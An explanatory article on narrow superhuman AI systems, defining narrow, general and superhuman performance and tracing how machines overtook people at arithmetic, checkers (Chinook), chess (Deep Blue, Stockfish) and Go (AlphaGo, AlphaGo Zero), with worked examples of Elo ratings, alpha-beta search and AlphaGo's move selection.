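# Narrow superhuman systems, from calculators and Deep Blue to AlphaFold, and what they show about general AI

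## What do "narrow" and "superhuman" mean?

A narrow superhuman system is a machine that does one task better than any person and does little or nothing else. The pocket calculator is the most familiar example. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold made headlines. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in 2016. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hardly anyone thought these machines were generally more intelligent than people.

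Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made that record harder to interpret. A single model can write essays, software and mathematical proofs, and at some of these tasks it can outdo most or even all people. Researchers disagree about whether this continues the older pattern or breaks with it. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about what "narrow" and "superhuman" mean, and the definitions are easier to sort out first.

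### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A narrow system is one that people built or trained for one task, or a small fixed family of tasks, and that cannot do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. Deep Blue, for example, could not play checkers. This definition concerns only breadth, though some writers also include skill. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reserves "artificial narrow intelligence" for systems that perform a single function at human level or better, which awkwardly excludes a bad chess program. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) keeps breadth and skill separate. That seems the better choice here, because the central question is how the two relate.

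A general-purpose model is a single trained model that attempts many kinds of task when instructed, including tasks its makers never specified. ChatGPT runs on such models. A model can be general-purpose and still do most tasks badly.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a good deal, and Morris and colleagues reviewed nine. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan requires that a system be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already qualified, because breadth is what matters. Morris and colleagues answer that a system needs performance as well as breadth, and that a model which writes code but often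 gets it wrong does not yet qualify. People can therefore disagree about whether a model is AGI even when they agree on the facts about it.

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each excels in a single domain.

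### What "superhuman" leaves open

Superhuman means better than the best human at a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. Most claims of superhuman skill state at most one of these. Genewein and colleagues ask which tasks and which humans the term refers to, then set the details aside, which is reasonable in a report about what might come after AGI. For narrow systems, those details are central. A claim of superhuman skill is incomplete until it specifies the task, the humans used for comparison, the conditions, and whether average or worst-case performance counts.

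It can be hard to specify the task at which a system is superhuman. "Chess" means standard chess under the usual rules, and an engine's strength there does not carry over to a variant with different rules unless someone adapts the engine. "Persuasion" is harder to specify because it covers many different tasks. Calling a program "superhuman at persuasion" would imply that it excels at all of them, but it might talk strangers into giving a few dollars to charity more reliably than any fundraiser and still be very bad at talking an addict into treatment.

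Whether a system is superhuman also depends on which humans it is compared with. Beating the median adult at radiology means nothing because the median adult cannot read an X-ray, but a system that beats the median radiologist might be valuable. Harder comparisons are with the champion, a team, or a person or team with good tools. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

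Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison should have tools, and suggest that it depends on the use. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, it makes little sense to compare it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative to the self-driving car has them. But if the humans have tools, the baseline rises whenever the tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. They rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology and learning available in 2010.

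The conditions of a comparison include time, hardware, information and money. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which an average crowd worker gets about 64%. It attempted every puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, whereas a person charges about $5. The result was superhuman if only accuracy counts, but not if price does, because o3 cost hundreds of times more. Judgments that depend on price also become outdated quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023.

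The last choice is whether to judge a system by its average or its worst-case performance. Strong Go programs beat professionals in ordinary play but have lost to odd strategies that a human player would see through, so a system can be superhuman on average and subhuman in the worst case. Average performance is what matters to someone who wants a sparring partner, but the worst case matters far more to someone who relies on a system while an adversary looks for its weaknesses.

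### From subhuman to optimal

With those four things fixed, performance falls on a scale. A subhuman system does worse than most people who do the task. A par-human system sometimes beats them and sometimes loses. A high-human system beats nearly everyone except the very best, and a superhuman system beats the very best too. The top of the scale is optimal performance, which nothing could improve on. Home computers played chess about as well as strong amateurs in 1991, and by about 2006 an ordinary personal computer could beat anyone. Checkers programs can now play optimally, because researchers completed a proof in 2007 that a program can follow to avoid ever losing from the normal starting position.

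A system can be optimal without being superhuman. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect program can't play it better than the best humans. How far a system can surpass the best human depends on the task. In arithmetic, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person.

For years after chess engines overtook the champions, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine alone. That advantage seems to have ended around 2016 or 2017, when human advice no longer improved the engine's play. Engines were therefore superhuman against a lone player a decade or more before they were superhuman against a player with tools.

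### Measuring the gap in chess

Chess has an unusually good measure. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

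Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76. Because of the 400 in the formula, each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

When an engine rated 3700 plays a human rated 2837, the difference Rb - Ra is -863, and dividing by 400 gives about -2.16. Ten to that power is about 0.007, so the engine's expected score is E = 1/1.007, or about 0.993. Over a thousand games, the human would be expected to score about seven points. That could mean fourteen draws and no wins, or seven wins and no draws, because the formula does not distinguish between them.

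These inputs are realistic. *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, a rating of 2840 on the March list of FIDE, the world chess federation. ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026) gives him 2823 in August. One prominent engine list puts Stockfish, a free program and probably the strongest engine, at about 3650. Using 3650 and 2823 changes the answer only slightly, to 0.992.

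The third decimal is unreliable, however. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (actual score - expected score), where FIDE sets K at 10 for top players. Ratings therefore depend on results within a pool of players who play one another, and they have no meaning outside it. Carlsen's rating comes from games between humans, while Stockfish's comes from games between engines on fixed hardware and at fixed time limits. Very few games connect the two pools, though one Swedish association calibrated its engine list against games with people in 2000, when engines were far weaker than today's.

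Engine ratings also depend on which openings the testers choose, because near-perfect players draw most of their games from the normal starting position. In human chess, weaker players tend to score somewhat better against stronger ones than the formula predicts, so an extrapolation across 863 points is shaky.

Even so, chess engines are clearly stronger than the best human players. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish with handicaps in his favor. He had help from an older engine in two games, and Stockfish started a pawn down in the other two. Stockfish also played without its library of openings and its tables of solved endgames. It won each pair of games 1.5 to 0.5. Four games are a small sample, but engines have become much stronger since. Chess has an agreed task, an agreed champion and results that need no interpretation,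 and engines are superhuman at it by any reasonable reading of the word.

### Radiology, where the answer depends

CheXNet, a model from 2017, looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In a test by its developers, it did better than three of four radiologists. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on whether a system has to beat every expert or only most of them.

The model looks very strong compared with the whole population, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. It also beat three of the four radiologists tested, but that sample is too small to show how it compares with the profession. It fails the strict definition because the fourth radiologist outscored it. If that radiologist had been ill on the day of the test, the model would have beaten every human present without being any better at finding pneumonia. Chess avoids this problem because players compete in public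 and FIDE ranks them. Nobody keeps such a list for radiologists, so we don't know who is best at reading chest X-rays.

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on the measure as much as on the group of people it is compared with. A pneumonia detector can miss cases or raise false alarms, and setting it to flag more images reduces misses but increases false alarms. A clinic that fears missed cases and a clinic that is short of beds could therefore correctly rank the same model and the same doctor in opposite orders. Detecting pneumonia is also only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists look for many conditions at once, often with earlier scans and the patient's history available, and most work that people care about is more like this than like chess.

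### A grid of skill and breadth

Morris and colleagues created the most widely used classification of these distinctions, a grid with six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column covers systems for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers systems for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The entries in the general column reflect their assessment as of September 2023.

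| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work by people online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
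| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

The calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic and would belong at Level 5 on performance alone, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0, the level for things they do not count as AI. Deep Blue beat the world champion but reaches only Level 4. That placement is defensible, because Deep Blue won one six-game match by a single point, and estimates put its rating at about 2850, level with today's best players. AlphaFold gets Level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues call all these placements approximate.

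The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so writing in English is measured against literate, fluent adults. Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI, which matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, with the grid's Competent level, although that level is measured against skilled people. The two standards are close for reading a newspaper but far apart for surgery planning or tax law.

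Of the four missing specifications, the grid fixes the comparison group but has no place for cost or worst-case failure. Morris and colleagues do note that a system's rating can drop in use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work.

The general column has a harder gap. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share counts as most, beyond guessing that it is very high and probably short of 100%. Under this rule, a model can be superhuman at a dozen things and still rank low overall if it fails at enough ordinary ones. A system that is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others has a jagged profile. Chatbots in 2023 had a mildly jagged profile, rated Competent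 at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks. By June 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to be AGI.

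## How did machines surpass people at arithmetic, checkers and chess?

The first machines to surpass people followed methods that engineers had worked out and built into gears, code or silicon. They carried out these methods faster than a person could, without learning anything. Arithmetic came first because people already had exact rules for it.

### Arithmetic

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories and armies employed computers to do long calculations, such as those for the positions of stars or the ranges of guns. A mathematician broke each problem into additions and multiplications, and the computers did them on paper or with a desk calculator.

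A mechanical calculator stores each digit as the position of a toothed wheel. Adding 4 turns the wheel by four teeth. When a wheel passes 9, it carries by moving the wheel to its left forward by one. To multiply a number by 23, the machine adds it three times, shifts one place and adds it twice more. Electric models replaced the hand crank with a motor, but a person still had to key in every number.

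On November 12, 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between an electric calculator and an abacus. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal ministry, faced Private Thomas Wood, whom the Army had picked through a contest as the best calculator operator in Japan. Matsuzaki won 4 points to 1, according to Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*. He won addition, subtraction, division and a mixed set of problems, while Wood won multiplication. Matsuzaki added fifty numbers in about 75 seconds, and Wood needed two minutes.

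It is unclear why Wood got the point for multiplication. In Kojima's printed table, each man won one heat, and in the remaining heat both got four of five problems right but Matsuzaki finished 37 seconds sooner. A newspaper caption, *Ancient Machine Wins*, gave the abacus an average lead of about 30 seconds, but the average lead in the table is about 17 seconds.

Both men used tools, and Wood's was slow mainly because he had to enter numbers on a keyboard. On an abacus, entering a number also adds it. Electronic computers no longer needed a person to key in each step. ENIAC, which the US Army had unveiled nine months before the contest, could do about 5,000 additions a second. Matsuzaki would have needed about two hours to do that many at his contest pace.

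People still had to choose which sums to do on a desk calculator and notice when an answer made no sense. They also had to set up ENIAC again for each new problem.

### Looking ahead in a game

Checkers and chess have exact rules too, but these only determine which moves are legal. To find a good move, programs use tree search, which examines the positions that sequences of moves could lead to. The basic method, minimax, assumes the machine will pick the move with the highest score for itself and the opponent will pick the reply that makes the machine's score lowest.

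Suppose the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. Higher scores are better for the machine.

| Machine's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 7 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 8 | 1 |

The machine plays A. Move B could lead to a 9, but a competent opponent would choose the reply worth 2.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer with less work. The program examines A first and finds that it guarantees a score of 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold the machine to 2 or less, and the program drops B without looking at the 9 or the 7. The first reply to C scores 6, which leaves C in contention, but the second scores 1, so the program rejects C and skips the 8. It has scored six positions instead of nine. The name refers to two bounds that the program updates as it searches.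 Alpha is the score the machine can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit it.

The saving is much larger in deeper trees. Programmers measure depth in ply, where one ply is a move by one player. If each position offers b moves, a full search to a depth of d ply covers about b^d positions, and alpha-beta examines only about b^(d/2) of them in the best case. With ten moves per position and a depth of 12, that means a million positions instead of a trillion. The best case requires the program to look at the strongest moves first, so programmers put a lot of effort into finding ways to guess which those are.

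Even so, the search rarely reaches the end of the game. The program has to stop earlier and estimate who is ahead, using a formula called an evaluation function. A simple one for chess counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, then subtracts points for an exposed king.

Near the end of the game, an endgame table can replace the estimate with an exact answer. Programmers build the table by working backward from positions whose result is obvious. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to one the opponent wins. Any other position is a draw.

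### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta combined all these parts in Chinook, a checkers program they began in 1989. Its evaluation function added up about two dozen features of a position, with weights the team set by hand. They also tried setting the weights automatically, including with neural networks, but got worse results.

Much of the work consisted of correcting the program's recurring misjudgments. One type of trap, in which a player gives up one piece to capture two, caused about half of the worst ones. The team worked out eight million abstract versions of the trap in advance and stored the answers in a table. Adding this table and a few simpler patterns removed roughly three quarters of the major errors.

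The best human checkers player was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counted seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, two of them to the program Chinook. During an exhibition match in 1990, Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move and Tinsley immediately told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead, and its score showed it ahead. Tinsley won, and Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to detect the mistake.

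That year Chinook also finished second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. The checkers federations refused to approve the match. Tinsley, who was bored with human opponents, resigned his title and agreed to play anyway. The embarrassed federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

Tinsley won the match against Chinook in London in August 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. It was closer than the final score suggests, as Chinook led 2-1 until its team gave up a game in a drawn position. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reported that Tinsley went to church the next day, a Sunday, and that Schaeffer thought he looked like a new man when he came back on Monday.

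For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Chinook had a faster computer and twelve times as many stored openings. Deseret News' *Champion vs. Machine in Checkers* gave its speed as 12 million plays a minute. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of his health, and under the rules the title passed to Chinook, making it the first program to take a world championship from a human in any game. Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer a few days later, and he died the following April. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) called the victory bittersweet.

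The organizers flew in Don Lafferty, whom the Chinook team considered the second-best human player, to challenge for the title. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records a 1-1 tie with 18 draws. Chinook won a rematch in January 1995 1-0, with 31 draws.

Although none of this shows that Chinook was better than Tinsley, it was very probably better than everyone else. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and lost one, because of a programming error.

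### Solving checkers

After Tinsley's death, the team could settle the matter only by making the program unbeatable. Solving a game means working out the result when neither side makes a mistake. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no way to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the result for every possible position. They weakly solved checkers, proving that perfect play leads to a draw.

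The proof worked from both ends of the game. Endgame tables covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, so a forward search from the starting position only had to reach the tables. Players must capture when they can, which clears the board quickly. The search could also skip most positions, because proving that a player can draw requires only one adequate answer to each move the opponent might try. The team needed to analyze only 19 of the about 300 three-move openings. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions.

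The team took seven years, until 1996, to compute the tables for eight pieces. When they restarted the project in 2001, faster computers could produce the same tables in a month. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that the result was a computational proof rather than a formal mathematical one, because nobody can check every calculation. A single miscopied bit could have made the result wrong, and the team caught such errors every few months.

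Solving a game is different from beating people at it. Chinook was beating nearly everyone more than a decade before the proof. The proof guarantees a draw, but it may not contain the moves that punish an opponent's mistake. Chinook was much better at winning. When it found that a game was a draw, it chose the drawing move most likely to lead a person into error. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, the official human champion, by three wins to none with nine draws. It had earlier announced a draw in all three games it won.

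Chinook could do nothing outside checkers. Its tables held checkers positions, and its weights applied to checkers features. The team's methods were easier to transfer, but people had to adapt them, as a bioinformatics company did with the research on searching very large data sets.

### Deep Blue

Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, far too many for the approach that solved checkers. IBM relied on speed instead. Feng-hsiung Hsu worked on chess hardware at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s before joining IBM. His early machine ChipTest examined 50,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was about 4,000 times faster, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in *BYTE*.

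The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips. Every chip could generate moves, score positions and run its own alpha-beta search. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, put each chip's speed at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 could in theory have examined about a billion. The machine averaged about 200 million, because it is hard to divide a tree search among many processors without leaving some idle or doing unnecessary work. A leading home chess program at the time examined 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second.

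Deep Blue also needed chess knowledge. Its designers took evaluation terms from chess books and added others to address computers' known weaknesses. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to test the machine and improve its chess knowledge full-time. But the IBM programmer Joseph Hoane said in Horgan's interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably".

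Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Kasparov. In Philadelphia in February 1996, it won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4-2. In New York in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½-2½.

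Most of the dispute over the New York match came from the second game. Deep Blue passed up a queen move that would have won material and played a quiet bishop move that kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. Kasparov resigned, then learned the next day that he could have forced a draw by checking the king endlessly. He could not understand how a computer could find the bishop move but miss the draw, and he suggested that a human had intervened.

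Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, attribute the choice to how the program searched. Deep Blue first favored the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search continued, so the program spent about 15 minutes on its decision instead of the usual three. Its search was deep enough to find the advantages of the bishop move, but the drawing checks lay a few ply beyond. Search programs commonly behave this way, and nobody has produced evidence of cheating.

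People also disagree about why Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move in the last game, which he lost. Schaeffer and Plaat think he probably played two familiar moves in the wrong order. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew the move allowed a strong sacrifice but assumed that Deep Blue's stored openings did not include it.

### The match conditions and the missing rematch

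Kasparov had a better complaint, that IBM's team could study his whole career but prepared its new machine in secret. Chinook's programmers had done much the same to Tinsley. They hid their new openings and changed the evaluation function before both title matches, so that he prepared for a different version of the program from the one he played.

IBM's team could also change the program between games. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Horgan after the 1996 match that the rules allowed this but the team had been cautious because it had no time to test changes properly. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports IBM's position that, in the 1997 match, changes between games were within the rules and no human interfered during play. IBM refused Kasparov's request for the machine's logs but later published them.

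Kasparov wanted another match. In a statement reprinted in the blog post *deep blue* (2005), he proposed ten games with a rest day between each, supervised by an independent panel, and asked to study ten of the machine's practice games beforehand. He predicted that he would win 6-4. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue.

In 1996, before Deep Blue's 1997 victory, team manager Chung-Jen Tan told Horgan that IBM was using chess to learn about parallel processing and would move on when it had no more to learn from the game. Publicity may also have played a part in IBM's decision to stop. The company valued the free advertising from the 1996 match at more than $250 million, and after 1997 it could have lost a rematch.

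Without a rematch, the sample is very small. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Across both matches Kasparov scored 6½ to Deep Blue's 5½, although the 1997 machine was stronger than the one he beat in 1996. The 1997 result in New York shows that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

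Deep Blue left some chess decisions to people. It never accepted draws, so the team had to answer Kasparov's offers. In the fifth game of their 1996 match, the team turned one down and lost. Deep Blue's chips had the rules of chess built into their circuits and could not be used for anything else. IBM's Tan said the project was "not AI", and Campbell, also at IBM, thought that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think.

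### Chess engines after Deep Blue

Chess programs soon stopped needing special hardware. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4-2. It examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Newer programs searched more selectively, spending little time on moves that looked poor and following the promising ones further. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this can change which move the program chooses, because a move that looks poor is sometimes the best one, but in practice the extra depth was worth the risk. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a fairly steady rise in the best engine's rating from 1984 to 2018, with one unusual jump in 2008, when a strong new program and faster test computers arrived together.

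For most of this period, people still wrote the evaluation functions. Stockfish's programmers defined features such as pawn structure and king safety, then adjusted their weights by having versions of the program play huge numbers of games against each other. In 2020 they added a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets by training on examples. Yu Nasu had invented the network's design, known as NNUE, for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

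The network learns from positions paired with scores, many of which come from earlier searches. A computer adjusts the numbers in the network until the network's estimates come close to those scores. The network can then estimate in one quick calculation a score that would otherwise require a search.

A chess engine evaluates millions of positions a second, so its evaluation network must be fast. The network's input is a list of which pieces stand on which squares in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few entries, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. The network still takes longer to evaluate a position than handwritten rules did, but it is accurate enough to make the engine considerably stronger. Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation entirely in 2023.

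Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, so it looks ahead in broadly the way Deep Blue did. But nobody has to tell it what a good position looks like, which Chinook's programmers tried and failed to achieve in the 1990s. Stockfish remains a narrow system. Its network takes in a chess position and returns a number, and the engine would need new code and training to play checkers.

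## How did learning systems surpass people at Go?

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules are simpler than those of chess, yet in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, good amateurs could still easily beat the best Go programs.

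### Why the methods from chess failed

A typical position offers about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go. Even with the best possible alpha-beta pruning, looking 12 moves ahead, six by each player, requires searching about 35^6 positions in chess, or 1.8 billion, and 250^6 in Go, or 240 trillion. At Deep Blue's average speed, this would take nine seconds for chess and two weeks for Go. Go games often last more than 200 moves, so even that search would cover only a small part of the game.

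Faster computers could have made up some of the difference, but the evaluation function was a harder problem. Counting pieces gives a chess program a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which can depend on stones on the other side of the board. Strong players judge this partly by feel and struggle to explain how. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn.

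### Self-play and random games

Self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself, had its first great success in backgammon. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. The network's weights were random at first. The program played both sides, always choosing the move that gave the side whose turn it was the best estimated chance of winning.

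After every move, the program moved the network's estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one. If the network gave one position a 60% chance of winning and the next one 70%, the first estimate was probably too low. At the end of the game, the program used the actual result instead of an estimate. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. One version trained on 1.5 million games and used some features that Tesauro had designed by hand. It lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

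Nobody matched this backgammon result in Go for more than twenty years. Backgammon may be unusually suitable for self-play because the dice lead the program into new positions whatever moves it prefers. Go has no dice, so a program that plays itself can keep returning to the same kinds of position and never learn about the rest.

Go programs first improved a lot through a different idea, Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. To evaluate a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with mostly random moves and counts the wins. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 such games, the program scores the position as 0.6 for Black. Random play is poor, but it is equally poor on both sides, so the side with the better position tends to win more often.

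The program concentrates these games on moves that have done well so far. In each round it follows such moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree. It adds that position, plays a random game from there and updates the average result of every move along the path. This average covers everything the program has tried after a move, whereas alpha-beta search takes the move's value from a single line of best play. With enough rounds, the program mostly follows the best replies, so the average approaches the minimax value.

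By 2015 the best programs of this kind played like strong amateurs. They could beat professionals only when given several extra stones at the start.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo still searched a tree of possible moves, but it used neural networks to select which moves to examine and to estimate who was ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board.

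DeepMind began with a policy network, which takes in a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, raising the probability of the move the human had played in each position. In positions it had not seen before, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier attempt by other researchers. DeepMind also trained a cruder predictor that was right only 24% of the time but ran 1,500 times faster, so that the program could play games out to the end.

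A network that copies people learns which moves are popular, but popular moves do not always win. DeepMind therefore had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct examples. The new network beat the original in about 80% of games.

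The next step was to train a value network to judge positions, which nobody had managed to do with hand-written rules. The stronger policy network played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. Positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so a network trained on all of them memorized games instead of learning to judge positions.

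During a game, AlphaGo evaluated each new position in its tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. To decide where to look next, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is the probability that the policy network assigns to it. "Visits" is the number of times the search has tried the move, and "total visits" is the number for all moves in the position. The constant c controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P but few visits. The bonus shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so Q matters more.

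Suppose the search has made 100 visits in total, two of them to other moves, and c is 1.25.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, Q | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Policy probability, P | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Visits | 79 | 19 |
| Bonus | 1.25 × 0.64 × 10/80 = 0.10 | 1.25 × 0.32 × 10/20 = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The program looks at B next because it has examined B much less than A, even though A has the better record and the policy network gives it a higher probability. Suppose the new position after B is worth only 0.20. B's average falls to 0.485 and its total to 0.676, while A's total is now 0.680, so the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the highest average, because one or two lucky results can inflate the average of a move it has barely tried.

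DeepMind took P from the network that copied human moves, although the other policy network played better. The search worked better with the network that copied human moves, probably because people consider a wider variety of moves.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5-0 in a private match. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. He was a professional but far weaker than the top players, so the result didn't show how AlphaGo would do against them.

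In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won 4-1. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators. The policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, but the search rated it highly. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was about equally improbable, according to DeepMind. Because the policy network gave the move such a low probability, the selection rule gave it almost no bonus, and the search had hardly examined it. AlphaGo replied badly and lost the game, but its estimate of its chances did not drop until around move 87.

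A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3-0 in Wuzhen, China. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that Master ran on a single machine and used a tenth as much computation as the version that beat Lee. That earlier version had examined about 100,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

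Three games against Ke Jie are too few to establish whether he or the program was stronger. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a better argument, based on games between programs. In October 2017, a newer program beat the Ke Jie version in 89 of 100 games. If the Ke Jie version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half against him, so it is reasonable to date superhuman Go to 2017. Like the Elo formula, this argument assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others. It usually does, but KataGo, a later program, was an exception.

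### Doing without human games, special design and rules

The newer program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It was given only the rules and started from random play. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the value of a position, and the program no longer played games out at random to evaluate positions.

AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because its network played better with search than without. The network suggests moves, the search examines them, and the share of visits that each move receives is a better guide than the network's first guess. If the network gives a move 10% and the search spends 40% of its visits there, training pushes the network's figure toward 40%. It also pushes the network's value estimate toward the actual result of the game. The better network then improves the next search. Apart from a small penalty that stops the network's numbers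 from growing too large, training tries to minimize

(z - v)² - Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of z. The sum is over the possible moves. For each move, π is its share of the visits and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner well, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares.

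Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after three days it won a match against that version 100-0. It overtook AlphaGo Master after 21 days and beat it 89-11 after 40 days.

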